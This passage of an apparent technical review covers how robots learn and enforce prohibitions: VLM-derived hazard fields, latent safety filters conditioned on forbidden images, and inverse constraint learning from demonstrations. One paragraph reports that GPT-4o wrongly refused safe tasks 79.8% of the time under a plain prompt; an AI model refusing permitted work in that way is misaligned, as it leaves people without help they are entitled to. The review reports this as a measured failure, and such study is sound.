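The main risk is now that the software wrongly counts an object as movable. The method adds nearby points to a movable object so that gaps in its outline don't leave pieces behind. A vase close enough to an empty box could therefore lose its protection. The method also protects only things that reflect the laser, so it can't mark the empty air above a laptop as off-limits.

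For that kind of hazard, a vision-language model has to recognise the danger as well as the object. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how often seven models failed to name a hazard when given an ordinary written prompt and when required to call predefined functions. One such function, "avoid above", takes the cup and the laptop as inputs.

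| Model | Hazards missed, prompt | Hazards missed, functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 23.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 23.6% |
| GPT-6 | 2.5% | 3.8% |

The functions helped GPT-4o, which also stopped refusing safe tasks. With the written prompt, it had wrongly refused 79.8% of the time. But four of the seven models missed more hazards with the functions, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had missed almost none without them. A fixed format makes the answers easier to turn into a map, but apparently makes some models' answers less complete. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues used GPT-4o for their robot experiments because GPT-6 cost more than four times as much.

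### The forearm and the carried object

Even a complete map can fail if the planner checks too little of the robot against it. VoxPoser usually plans a path for the gripper alone. If that path clears the vase by 5 cm and the mug sticks out 7 cm from the gripper, the mug hits the vase. The forearm can also hit it, because it swings through space that the gripper never enters. Huang and colleagues list gripper-only planning as a limitation and consider planning for the whole arm a better choice.

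Khatib had a solution to this problem in 1986. He applied the repulsion to the closest point of each part of the arm, and could lengthen the last part in the calculation to allow for a tool or a load. Planning for the whole arm takes more computation because it involves every joint, while a path for the gripper is a line through a 3D grid. Lee and colleagues also look up the risk only at the gripper, even though their field depends on what the gripper holds. Their planner distinguishes water from a banana, but would treat a small cup of water the same as a wide tray of it.

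Sosa Guzmán and colleagues check the carried object itself. From the camera image and depth data, their software builds a box around the cup, and a column above the laptop up to a fixed height. After blurring the column, it computes a function $\Gamma$ that is above 1 outside the hazardous region, 1 on its surface and below 1 inside. It then takes the lowest value over a set of points $w_i$ on the box, such as its corners and the centres of its faces:

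$$\Gamma_{\text{cup}}=\min_i \Gamma(w_i)$$

The lowest value is the right one to use, because a single corner over the laptop breaks the rule. During the motion, a controller bends the cup's path away from the region as this value approaches 1. The check could still miss a hazard narrower than the gaps between the points. The box also leaves out the forearm, which would matter for a rule against touching a vase.

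This method was compared with ordinary obstacle avoidance in simulation. A run counted as safe only if the carried object never entered the hazardous region.

| Scene | Obstacle avoidance: completed / completed safely | With hazard field: completed / completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Moving coffee next to a laptop | 40% / 10% | 70% / 60% |
| Opening a drawer with a plant nearby | 100% / 0% | 100% / 80% |
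| Moving a dripping raw steak | 100% / 0% | 75.8% / 57.6% |

Across these scenes and three harmless variants, the two methods completed almost the same share of tasks on average, 90.0% and 89.4%, but their average rates of safe completion were 51.7% and 81.4%. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, calls a run that reaches its goal but causes harm an "unsafe success". With the steak, every run that used obstacle avoidance was an unsafe success.

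On a real arm, the hazard field kept the coffee away from the laptop in all five runs, while obstacle avoidance did so in one of five. With the steak, the hazard field completed four of five runs safely, and obstacle avoidance completed one safely. Five runs per scene are too few to show that violations are rare, and in simulation the hazard field still carried coffee over the laptop in some completed runs.

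Its vocabulary is also limited to five spatial relations: above, below, inside, between and in collision. A person can't use them to forbid holding a plastic bowl near a hot stove for more than a few seconds, because the harm depends on time as well as place. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues leave for future work the hazards that grow with exposure.

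## Showing the robot an image of what must not happen

A photograph can show a spill or a toppled stack of blocks, which relations such as "above" and "between" can't describe. A person could therefore give the robot a picture of the outcome to prevent. The picture doesn't show that the outcome is forbidden. The person conveys that by giving the picture to software that treats every picture it receives as forbidden, just as a goal-image planner treats every picture as a goal.

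### How a latent safety filter works

Software called a latent safety filter does this by evaluating states from their latents. Engineers who know the shape and position of everything on the table can compute a filter from that geometry. A latent safety filter suits failures that are hard to describe in coordinates, such as the toppled blocks in the simulation by Nakamura and colleagues.

The method uses a failure classifier, $\ell$. People mark the frames that show a failure in recorded robot runs. Engineers then train $\ell$ to give a latent $z$ a positive number if the state it represents is acceptable and a negative number if it is a failure. The failure set is every latent with $\ell(z)\le 0$.

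The classifier judges only the present moment, so the filter also needs a value $V$ that looks ahead:

$$V(z)=\min\bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\bigr\}$$

Here $z'$ is the latent that the world model predicts after action $a$. Taking the maximum amounts to assuming that the robot does its best to avoid failure, and taking the minimum makes $V$ the lowest score along the way. Suppose the mug has just bumped the vase, which is rocking but still upright, and $\ell$ is 0.4. If the vase will fall whatever the arm does, and a fallen vase scores −0.6, then $V$ is already −0.6. If the arm can back away so that the score never drops below 0.1, $V$ is 0.1.

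For training, *AnySafe* and related systems mix in some of the present score:

$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\bigr\}$$

As long as $\gamma$ is below 1, repeated updates converge on a single answer. The closer $\gamma$ is to 1, the closer that answer is to the first formula.

A reinforcement-learning algorithm learns $V$ together with a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest $V$. Training uses the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to break real vases. The recordings must still contain some failures for the classifier to learn from.

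While the robot works, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action. If $V$ of that result is above a threshold $\delta$, here close to zero, the robot takes the action. Otherwise it takes the fallback action. The proposals can come from a learned policy, a goal-image planner or a person with a joystick. The filter is a hard constraint on all of them, to the extent that its learned parts are accurate.

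However, the labels fix the prohibition in advance. If a person wants the robot to keep crumbs off the left side of the table today and the right side tomorrow, engineers have to relabel the recordings and train a second filter.

### Replacing the classifier with a picture

*AnySafe* removes this restriction by comparing the current scene with a picture the user supplies. The encoder turns the picture into a latent $z_c$, and the filter computes the cosine similarity between $z_c$ and the current latent $z$. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

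Comparing the latents directly works badly, because the features that matter for safety have too little influence on the result. The method therefore adds a projector, a small network that converts each latent into another list of numbers in which those features dominate. To train it, engineers take pairs of images and compute a target similarity from the true positions of the objects. In a simulated test with a car, the target for two images in which the car is $d$ metres apart is

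$$\max\left(1-\frac{d^2}{\sqrt2},\,-1\right)$$

Two images of the car in the same spot should score 1. If the car is half a metre away the target is about 0.82, and at one metre it is about 0.29. If $P$ is the projector, the failure set for the picture is

$$\mathcal F=\{z:\ -\operatorname{sim}(P(z),P(z_c))\le\delta\}$$

The minus sign makes the score fall as the scene becomes more similar to the forbidden picture. If $\delta$ is −0.8, every scene with a similarity of 0.8 or more counts as a failure.

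The value now depends on the picture as well as the scene, so the filter has to learn $V(z;z_c)$ for pictures that nobody has chosen yet. During training, the software repeatedly draws a random image from the recordings, treats it as forbidden, and trains the filter to avoid what it shows. Engineers train policies to reach any goal image in a similar way, using images from past runs as goals. After training, the user can change the prohibition by supplying a new picture, without retraining.

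### Setting the threshold

Someone still has to decide how similar is too similar. *AnySafe* does this by conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from held-out labelled examples so that the rate of missed failures stays below a chosen level $\alpha$. The examples are pairs of images that count as showing the same failure. For each of the $N$ pairs, the software computes the negative similarity and sorts the results. The threshold $\delta$ is the score in position

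$$\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil$$

counting from the smallest. With 99 similar pairs and $\alpha=0.1$, this is $0.9\times100$, so $\delta$ is the 90th smallest score.

If a new similar pair comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. At least 90 of those places are at or below $\delta$, so the filter recognises the new pair as a failure with a probability of at least 90%. With $\alpha=0.01$, the threshold would be the 99th smallest score, which is the largest, and the forbidden region would grow.

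This guarantee limits missed failures but not false alarms, so a threshold that classified every scene as a failure would satisfy it. The 90% is an average over pairs of images, so the filter may miss more than 10% of failures for one picture and fewer for another.

Another limitation is that calibration covers only the similarity score, while the filter uses the value $V$ to make decisions. The paper proves that if $V$ were exact, changing the threshold after training would give the same unsafe set as training a new filter for the new threshold. This lets an operator make the robot more or less cautious without retraining. But a learned $V$ isn't exact, and the paper assumes that its errors are small.

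### Tests with a car and a brush

The simulated car drives at a constant 1 m/s and can steer but not brake, so it can be in danger well before it crashes. A forbidden image shows the car at some position in the arena, and the failure set is a circle of radius 0.5 m around that position. The filter learned from images of 4,000 random drives. The paper compared the filter's outputs with an exact calculation for 50 forbidden images, and ran the fallback policy from 250 safe starting positions.

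| Filter | Dangerous states judged safe | Safe states judged dangerous | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any picture, with projector | 8.2% | 3.4% | 92.4% |
| Any picture, without projector | 48.0% | 0.9% | 83.6% |
| One fixed region, with classifier | 4.1% | 2.9% | 90.8% |
| Any region, given the true positions | 5.0% | 2.3% | 98.8% |

What the paper calls false-positive rates, in the first column, must be the shares of dangerous states that the filter judged safe, not rates of false alarms. The paper's precision and recall imply that about 78% of all states are "positive". This fits only if "positive" means safe, because the circle and the positions from which a crash is inevitable take up much less than half of the arena. The filter therefore missed almost half of the dangerous states without the projector, but adding the projector made it perform about as well as a filter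 built for a single region.

Calibration also controlled the size of the forbidden region. When pairs within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m of each other counted as similar, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, respectively. Between 8% and 12% of the runs still entered the failure set, although $\alpha$ was only 0.005. Most of these failures probably came from errors in the learned value and fallback policy, which the calibration doesn't cover.

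The projector works by discarding information, which can include information the filter needs. In one variant, the filter received only projected versions of the current scene and the forbidden picture, and just 50.4% of its runs stayed safe. The projector had kept the car's position but dropped its heading, and without the heading the filter can't determine whether the car will turn away in time.

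In the second test, a person steered a real Franka robot arm with a brush to sweep chocolates across a table. The world model learned from 1,300 trajectories, 300 steered by a person and 1,000 random. The projector used 300 trajectories labeled with the pixel positions of the chocolates. The forbidden image showed chocolates in the part of the table that was off-limits, so changing the image changed the off-limits area.

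To measure the filter's effect, the experimenters recorded 30 trajectories that swept the chocolates close to a forbidden region, then replayed the same actions with the filter on. The chocolates came closer than the threshold in less than 2% of states. Three fixed filters for three regions succeeded less often. When the image showed a forbidden place between two of those regions, only the filter that took the image as input detected any danger.

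Replayed actions are a fairly mild test because a recording doesn't react when the filter intervenes. A planner that keeps searching for a way to its goal might press against the edge of the forbidden region for much longer, giving the filter more chances to make a mistake.

### What the picture meant

A photograph of chocolates on the left side of a table could mean that nothing should lie there, that these chocolates shouldn't lie there, or that they shouldn't form a heap anywhere. In the sweeping test, the projector had already learned from position labels to match the positions of the chocolates, so the user's photograph could forbid only positions. If engineers had labelled the same recordings by heap size, the same photograph would have forbidden heaps of that size anywhere on the table.

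If a user supplied a photograph of a broken vase by the window, and the projector had learned from position labels, the filter would stop the robot from putting an intact vase by the window but would let it break the vase anywhere else. To forbid breakage, engineers would need labels that distinguish broken vases from whole ones wherever they stand. The calibration pairs also determine how far the prohibition extends beyond the exact scene in the photograph.

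In both tests, the picture therefore gave the robot little more information than a click on the table could have. The idea itself allows for more, since a projector could also learn from labels for spills or breakage. But the published tests don't show that a picture can express those prohibitions, or that the robot can work out from a picture alone which aspect of it the user objects to.

*AnySafe* lists its need for dense labels as a limitation. It also assumes that the forbidden image resembles something in the world model's training data, and leaves unfamiliar images to future work. This assumption is most limiting for outcomes like broken vases or wet laptops, where a picture would help most but training recordings are expensive to make. Chocolates on the wrong side of a table, by contrast, are easy to arrange and photograph. A user could ask an image generator for a picture of a broken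 vase, but if the training recordings contained none, the filter was never trained to avoid one.

The tests also used only one forbidden picture at a time. Suppose a tall vase is tipping, and one picture forbids a fall to the left while another forbids a fall to the right. The arm may be able to prevent either fall but not both. The value for each picture is acceptable on its own, even though one of the falls is inevitable. A filter for several pictures would have to learn the value of avoiding all of them at once.

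### Whether the latent contains the forbidden object

A projector can increase the influence of a feature in the latent, but it can't restore one that the encoder has dropped. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested how much such losses matter. If an encoder gives the same latent to two scenes, one where an action is safe and one where it is dangerous, a filter that receives only the latent can block the dangerous action only by blocking the safe one too.

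To measure this, they sort recorded transitions into cells. A transition is a state, an action taken in it, and the outcome. Those with similar latents and similar actions go into the same cell. If cell $j$ holds $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards, the overlap is the share of safe transitions that share a cell with at least one hazard:

$$D_0=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

For example, 100 safe transitions might fall in three cells. The first cell holds 50 and no hazards, the second holds 30 and one hazard, and the third holds 20 and nine hazards. The overlap is 50/100, or 0.5. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no hazard must refuse the last two cells, so it refuses at least half of all safe transitions. A trained classifier can do better because it can distinguish transitions within a cell, but it can't separate two scenes with the same latent and action.

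The test used a simulated U-shaped maze with a block at a random place. A planner pushed a ball toward a goal given as an encoded image. The encoders received two camera images along with the ball's position and speed, so only the images showed the block. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during five pushes or while braking afterwards. When a filter rejected an action, the ball braked.

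Mootz and colleagues compared three latents. The first was the world model's own, which the planner also used. The second came from a version of the world model that also learned to predict the safety labels. The third came from a separate, smaller encoder that learned only from the safety labels. Each latent had a classifier with a threshold calibrated to miss about 2% of hazards.

They also built 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair had the same ball, goal and action, and only the block's position differed, which made the action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. A filter separates a pair if it accepts the action in the safe scene and rejects it in the hazardous one.

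| | World model's own latent | World model trained with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |

The world model's latent contained almost no information about the block. Moving the block changed the latent by only about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between different scenes. The filter on this latent therefore rejected both actions in 484 pairs and accepted both in the other 116. The planner computed its distance to the goal image from the same latent, so that distance can't have reflected the block's position either.

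The last two rows of the table show how a calibrated filter can meet its target and still fail at the prohibition a person cares about. The target covers all hazards together. Most of them involved walls, and the filter could use the ball's position and speed to avoid those. It missed only 1.8% of hazards overall, but more than 15% of those due to the block. If the prohibition is about a vase, engineers need to calibrate and test the filter on hazards that involve the vase.

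The differences also appeared in the planner's results. In 109 of 150 runs, the ball could reach the goal without passing the block. The table shows goals reached as a share of those 109 runs and contacts as a share of all 150.

| Filter | Goals reached | Ended in wall contact | Ended in block contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| World model's own latent | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 32% | 0% | 1% |
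| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 6% | 1% |
| True state from the simulator | 74% | 3% | 0% |

Without a filter, the planner that followed the goal image hit something in almost half of its runs. This directly measures how often a planner with a goal image and no prohibition hits things, although a ball in a maze is very different from a robot arm in a kitchen. The filter on the world model's own latent prevented most contacts, mainly by stopping the ball. With the filter on the separate encoder's latent, the ball reached as many goals as without a filter, but it hit walls more often than with the other two latents.

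The results come from one maze and one world model, and the first two latents were each trained only once. In the planner test, the separate encoder was trained together with its classifier, while the other two had classifiers added later, so the comparison isn't perfectly even. Because Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filters on random actions, the 2% limit doesn't formally cover the actions a planner proposes.

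The scene pairs suggest a check to run before trusting a filter whose prohibitions are given as pictures. An engineer could encode one picture with the forbidden object in place and another without it, and see whether the latents differ. *AnySafe* would probably have passed this check in the sweeping test, because it used a ready-made image encoder and the projector could recover the chocolates' positions from the encoder's latents. With the latent from the maze, however, pictures of two different block positions would have specified the same prohibition.

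### Failures that the camera can't see

An encoder can keep everything in an image and still miss a hazard that the image doesn't show. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The arm had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C, but the wax's temperature is hard to judge from a colour image. In 20 trials, a latent safety filter that used only a colour camera failed to lift the pan 85% of the time. A filter with an added infrared camera lifted it every time.

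In one simulation, a vehicle stood on a hot area and had to leave before it overheated. In the colour images, burn damage became visible only after the vehicle had left. The filter trained on these images learned to keep the vehicle on the hot area, where the images never showed a failure, even as the vehicle overheated. With infrared images, the filter learned to drive off in time. The error came from the colour images, which gave the filter no visible sign to connect with the labels, even though the labels recorded the true temperature.

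The robot may need the extra sensor only during training. Kim and colleagues trained another world model that received only colour images but had to predict infrared images too. The filter built on this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It had learned that lifting the pan helps but still couldn't detect when this was necessary, so it tended to act early and at widely varying temperatures.

In their other experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour images showed a spill once it happened, but not whether the bottle contained anything beforehand. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the model that used only colour images predicted a less than 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model with a touch sensor on the gripper's finger made this mistake once.

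Conformal calibration can compensate for this, but it makes the camera-only filter block more harmless pours. The target was to let through at most 12% of spills, and with either filter the robot spilled in 14% of 50 new trials with full bottles. To reach that rate, the camera-only filter had to stop any movement with a predicted spill chance of 2% or more, compared with 24% for the filter with touch. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the camera-only filter allowed it in 18% of trials, and the filter with touch allowed it in 60%.

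A picture of coffee spilt over a laptop would have the same problem. It clearly shows what the person wants to prevent, but when the robot lifts an opaque mug, its camera can't see whether there is coffee inside. If the filter catches most spills, it will also interfere with many empty mugs.

### Unfamiliar scenes

The filter depends on the world model's predictions, which become unreliable in scenes unlike the recordings. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that had to avoid two regions. The training images never showed the car inside one of them. When the world model predicted the result of driving into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere, so the filter treated the move as safe.

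Their remedy is to forbid unfamiliar situations as well as known failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent. Where the recordings offer plenty of examples, the networks agree, and where there are few, they tend to disagree. If $u$ measures this disagreement and $\epsilon$ is the most that the filter tolerates, the classifier's score becomes

$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

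where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling constant. The score turns negative if the scene looks like a failure or if the networks disagree too much. Conformal calibration sets $\epsilon$, but it has only familiar recordings to work with. It therefore limits how often the filter treats a familiar situation as unfamiliar, and guarantees nothing about how many unfamiliar ones it catches.

Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one, from 1,000 starting positions. The arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with a filter for known failures, and 20% when the penalty for disagreement was added. The share of successful runs rose from 58% to 68% and then 72%. With the penalty, the filter intervened in about 38% of steps, compared with 7% without it, and 8% of runs ended with the task unfinished.

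They also replayed 50 recorded attempts at the block-stacking game Jenga in which a real robot had brought down the tower. With the new filter, the tower fell less often than with the filter for known failures alone. They add that nothing guarantees a failure rate of zero, because a world model can also be wrong about familiar scenes.

Combining this method with pictures of forbidden outcomes would partly address the problem of the vase that nobody broke in training. The robot might avoid tipping the vase because it can't predict what would follow. But in an ordinary home, a new tablecloth or a visitor's bag may be just as unfamiliar as a toppling vase, and a filter that forbids everything unfamiliar would keep stopping the robot needlessly.

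### Fixed guardrail costs

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made the most prominent general proposal for building prohibitions into such planners. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, his 2022 design includes an "intrinsic cost" that training can't change. It covers damage to the machine and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. A trainable critic predicts future values of this cost, a role similar to that of $V$ in a safety filter.

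In later lecture slides, LeCun (2023) calls the fixed part a guardrail objective and defines it as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The planner searches for the action sequence that minimises both this objective and a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal. For the mug and the vase, a goal image could supply the task objective, but a guardrail would have to supply the prohibition.

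"Immutable" here means that learning can't alter the guardrail, not that the guardrail is a hard constraint. If the planner adds the two objectives together, a finite guardrail cost is still a soft cost, and the slides include no rule to prevent this.

The proposal also leaves open how to write the cost function. A formula for "the vase is broken" has to start from something the machine can compute, which in a world-model planner is the latent. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses world models that make predictions in an abstract representation, which LeCun says should leave out details that nobody can predict. That makes prediction easier, but a guardrail may need a detail that is hard to predict. The latent in the maze had dropped a block that was plainly visible in the images.

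LeCun's more recent public remarks don't fill this gap. In October 2026, he said that developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft if people set proper safety standards, 박 (2026) reports from Seoul in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. The article doesn't describe how to turn such a standard into a cost function.

Latent safety filters offer one possible answer, but "immutable" describes them poorly. Their failure classifiers and projectors learn what to forbid from labelled examples instead of having it hard-coded. Household prohibitions also change from day to day, for example when a cake the robot had to avoid is no longer on the table. A designer could fix the rule "avoid whatever the forbidden picture shows" and let the user change the picture. But if engineers later retrain the encoder, the same latent values will represent different scenes, and the unchanged guardrail will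 block the wrong ones.

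## Inferring prohibitions from demonstrations

A person has to think of a forbidden outcome in advance to supply a picture of it. Demonstrations may convey a prohibition without anyone stating it, for example when a person carries the mug around the vase twenty times. Inverse constraint learning tries to infer from such recordings what the demonstrator treats as forbidden. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews the branch of this research that uses reinforcement learning.

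A recording shows only where the person went. Avoiding a place suggests a prohibition only if the person would otherwise have gone there. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two bridges. The lower bridge is the shorter way to the goal, but a lion sits on it. A robot trained in a simulator without the lion would take the lower bridge. If it sees an expert take the longer way, it can infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge, but not what. If the upper bridge were the shorter way, the expert's choice would reveal almost nothing about the lower one.

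### How much a detour proves

The robot therefore needs a model of what the person would do if nothing were forbidden. A common one assumes that people usually choose cheap paths but sometimes choose expensive ones. The probability of a path $\xi$ with cost $c(\xi)$ is

$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{-c(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'}e^{-c(\xi')}}$$

where the sum runs over all possible paths. A prohibition removes every path that enters the forbidden set, and the remaining paths share the probability. Let $m$ be the share of probability that the removed paths had before. If $N$ independent demonstrations all stay out of the forbidden set, they are more probable with the prohibition than without it by a factor of

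$$\left(\frac{1}{1-m}\right)^N$$

Suppose the reward is 0 for moving the mug straight over the vase and −3 for moving it around. The person takes the detour with probability $e^{-3}/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 0.047, if there is no prohibition, and always takes it if there is one. Observing a single detour therefore favours a prohibition by a likelihood ratio of about 21 to 1.

If going around an area is as easy as going through it, a person who is allowed to do either will go around half the time, so one demonstration of going around favours a prohibition by only 2 to 1. Five such demonstrations raise the ratio to 32 to 1. But if the person picked a route at random the first time and then repeated it out of habit, the five demonstrations provide little more evidence than one.

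Suppose the forbidden spot is in a far corner of the table, which 99% of paths would miss even without a prohibition. One demonstration that avoids the corner then favors a prohibition by 1.01 to 1. The robot would need about 300 such demonstrations to learn as much as it learned from the single detour.

The probability that a prohibition exists depends on both these ratios and the robot's initial estimate. If the robot initially gives a 1% chance that the space above the vase is off-limits, one detour with a ratio of 21 to 1 raises this to about 18%, and a second independent detour with the same ratio raises it to about 82%.

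### Searching for the most likely prohibition

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this comparison into an algorithm. They assume all candidate prohibitions are equally likely beforehand, so the best one rules out the paths with the most total probability without ruling out any demonstrated path. A candidate can be a place, a type of movement or a feature such as surface type.

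Without further restrictions, the best candidate would always be the one that forbids everything the person didn't do. The algorithm therefore adds one small prohibition at a time and stops when the next one would bring the predicted behaviour only slightly closer to the demonstrations.

In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found prohibitions of all three types. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left because the goal was to the right, so agents would rarely have made that move anyway. With few demonstrations or a lenient stopping rule, more of the inferred prohibitions were false.

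Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They estimated the cost of each path from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle, so they didn't have to assume how people walk when nothing is in the way. The algorithm detected the obstacle in the middle but missed some of its cells and marked three cells where there was no obstacle.

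A list of cells becomes unmanageable for a robot with many joints. Anwar and colleagues replace it with a neural network that rates each combination of state and action from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). Training alternates between the policy and the network. The policy learns in a simulator to collect as much reward as it can while avoiding whatever the network currently forbids. The network then raises its ratings for what the expert did and lowers them for what the policy did, so high-reward behaviour that the expert never shows tends to get lower ratings. An additional term in the training objective favours forbidding as little as possible.

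Anwar and colleagues tested this on two simulated walking robots that earned rewards for covering distance, with a region behind the starting point off-limits. The new policies and those from an imitation-based comparison method both performed about as well as the experts. The methods differed when the researchers transferred the prohibitions learned from a four-legged robot to a simple moving point and to the same robot with two disabled legs. With the comparison methods, the new robots committed no violations but earned less than robots that ignored the prohibition. The prohibitions those methods learned were apparently far too broad. A violation rate of zero doesn't show that a method has learned the right prohibition.

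### Cheaper paths that nobody took

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, reason without probabilities. If a demonstration is the cheapest permitted path, then any cheaper path the robot could physically follow must violate some unknown rule. Their method generates many such paths and looks for forbidden cells that explain why the person took none of them. Let $O(z)$ be 1 if cell $z$ is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. Then

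$$\sum_{z\ \text{on a demonstration}}O(z)=0,\qquad \sum_{z\ \text{on a cheaper path}}O(z)\ge 1$$

The second condition doesn't identify which cell on the lower-cost path is forbidden. But if that path differs from the demonstration in only one cell, that cell must be the forbidden one. The method therefore varies short stretches of each demonstration and leaves the rest unchanged.

In a 5-by-5 grid, there are about 33.5 million possible forbidden sets. The table shows how many remain consistent with the evidence.

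| Demonstrations | Using demonstrations only | Using cheaper paths too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three sets differ only in two cells, at least one of which is forbidden. No further demonstration could show which, because every more efficient path through one of these cells also passes through another cell that might be forbidden.

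The argument depends on demonstrators finding the path that minimizes the objective, which people rarely do. For recordings from a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues counted a path as certainly unsafe only if its objective value was less than 90% of the demonstration's. They gave paths between 90% and 100% a probability of being unsafe that declined across that range. The errors were larger than in their other experiments.

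Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, apply the idea to robots whose dynamics are unknown. They learn a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations, randomly alter short sequences of the expert's actions, and use the model to predict the results. If an altered sequence would have earned more reward than the original, they train a neural network to treat it as forbidden. Because the model generates these examples, the robot never has to carry out an unsafe action to provide one.

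In four simulated mazes, they compared this with an earlier method that also needs recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. A planner used each learned prohibition to plan a route to a goal. The figures give the share of time steps spent in a forbidden region.

| Maze | Earlier method | Zhang and colleagues | Planner given the true map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 17.4% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Wide | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
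| Disk | 14.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Zigzag | 20.9% | 9.3% | 6.0% |

Even with the true map, violations occurred in three mazes because the controller cut corners while following the planned path. The new method reduced violations in every maze, but they still took up 4% to 9% of the time. In five simulated robot-control tasks, it reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with the earlier method.

### From video to a real robot

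All of these methods need to know where things are. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, get this information from a depth camera. Their software outlines the objects, picks a few recognisable points on each, and follows those points through the video in three dimensions. It then looks for rules of a few set types. One type keeps a point $p$ on the moving object at least a distance $\sqrt\rho$ from the centre $c$ of another object:

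$$\lVert p-c\rVert^2\ge\rho$$

Another rule limits how far an object may tilt. The software estimates $\rho$ using the mathematical conditions for an optimal path under constraints. If a demonstration could have been shorter by passing closer to the vase, a constraint must have prevented it, so the software takes the distance from the vase at that point as its estimate of $\sqrt\rho$. The planner treats the rule as a hard constraint and adds a margin for errors in its predictions.

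In simulation, a car and a robot arm carrying a cup each avoided the obstacle in all 1,000 runs. Two arms dragging a rope avoided it in 92% of 100 runs. A comparison method that learns the demonstrator's preferences but no hard constraints avoided the obstacle in only 7% of runs with the car and 2% with the arm.

The real-robot tests covered driving around an obstacle, carrying a cup, moving a rope, pouring, and putting a hammer on a shelf. The robots committed no violations in 26 trials. But each task had only five or six trials, and five trials without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate as high as 45%. The learned distances were off by 0.4 to 4.5 cm.

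The available types of rule also limit what this method can learn. A minimum distance from the centre of a laptop forbids a sphere around that point, so a cup of water could still pass high above the laptop. A rule that measures only horizontal distance would forbid the whole column above it. Qiu and colleagues use horizontal distances in some tasks, but a person has to decide which type of distance fits.

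### Why the forbidden set stays uncertain

Better cameras and more recordings can't remove all of the uncertainty about which cells are forbidden. In the method of Chou and colleagues, a demonstration shows only that the cells it visits are allowed, and a path that scores better on the task's objective than the demonstration shows only that at least one cell on that path is forbidden. Forbidding every unvisited cell is therefore always consistent with the demonstrations.

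The method also can't establish that the middle of a forbidden region is forbidden. If an arm moves at most 5 cm per step, any path that gets more than 5 cm into the space above a laptop has already passed through another forbidden point, and the method can't determine which of the two points made the path unacceptable. Chou and colleagues prove that safe demonstrations can establish at most an outer shell as thick as one step. A complete shell would be enough to keep the same arm out, but in their experiments the method could usually establish only part of it.

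Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, identify a different ambiguity. A careful demonstrator avoids states where the vase is broken and every state from which breaking it is inevitable. The best behaviour is the same whether a constraint forbids only the broken states or both kinds, so safe demonstrations alone can't distinguish the two constraints. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the learner recovers the constraint that forbids both.

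In tests with a simulated car and about 200 pairs of starting points and goals, the inferred set of prohibited states resembled the set of states from which a crash was inevitable. It was larger for a sluggish car than for an agile one, although both avoided the same round obstacle.

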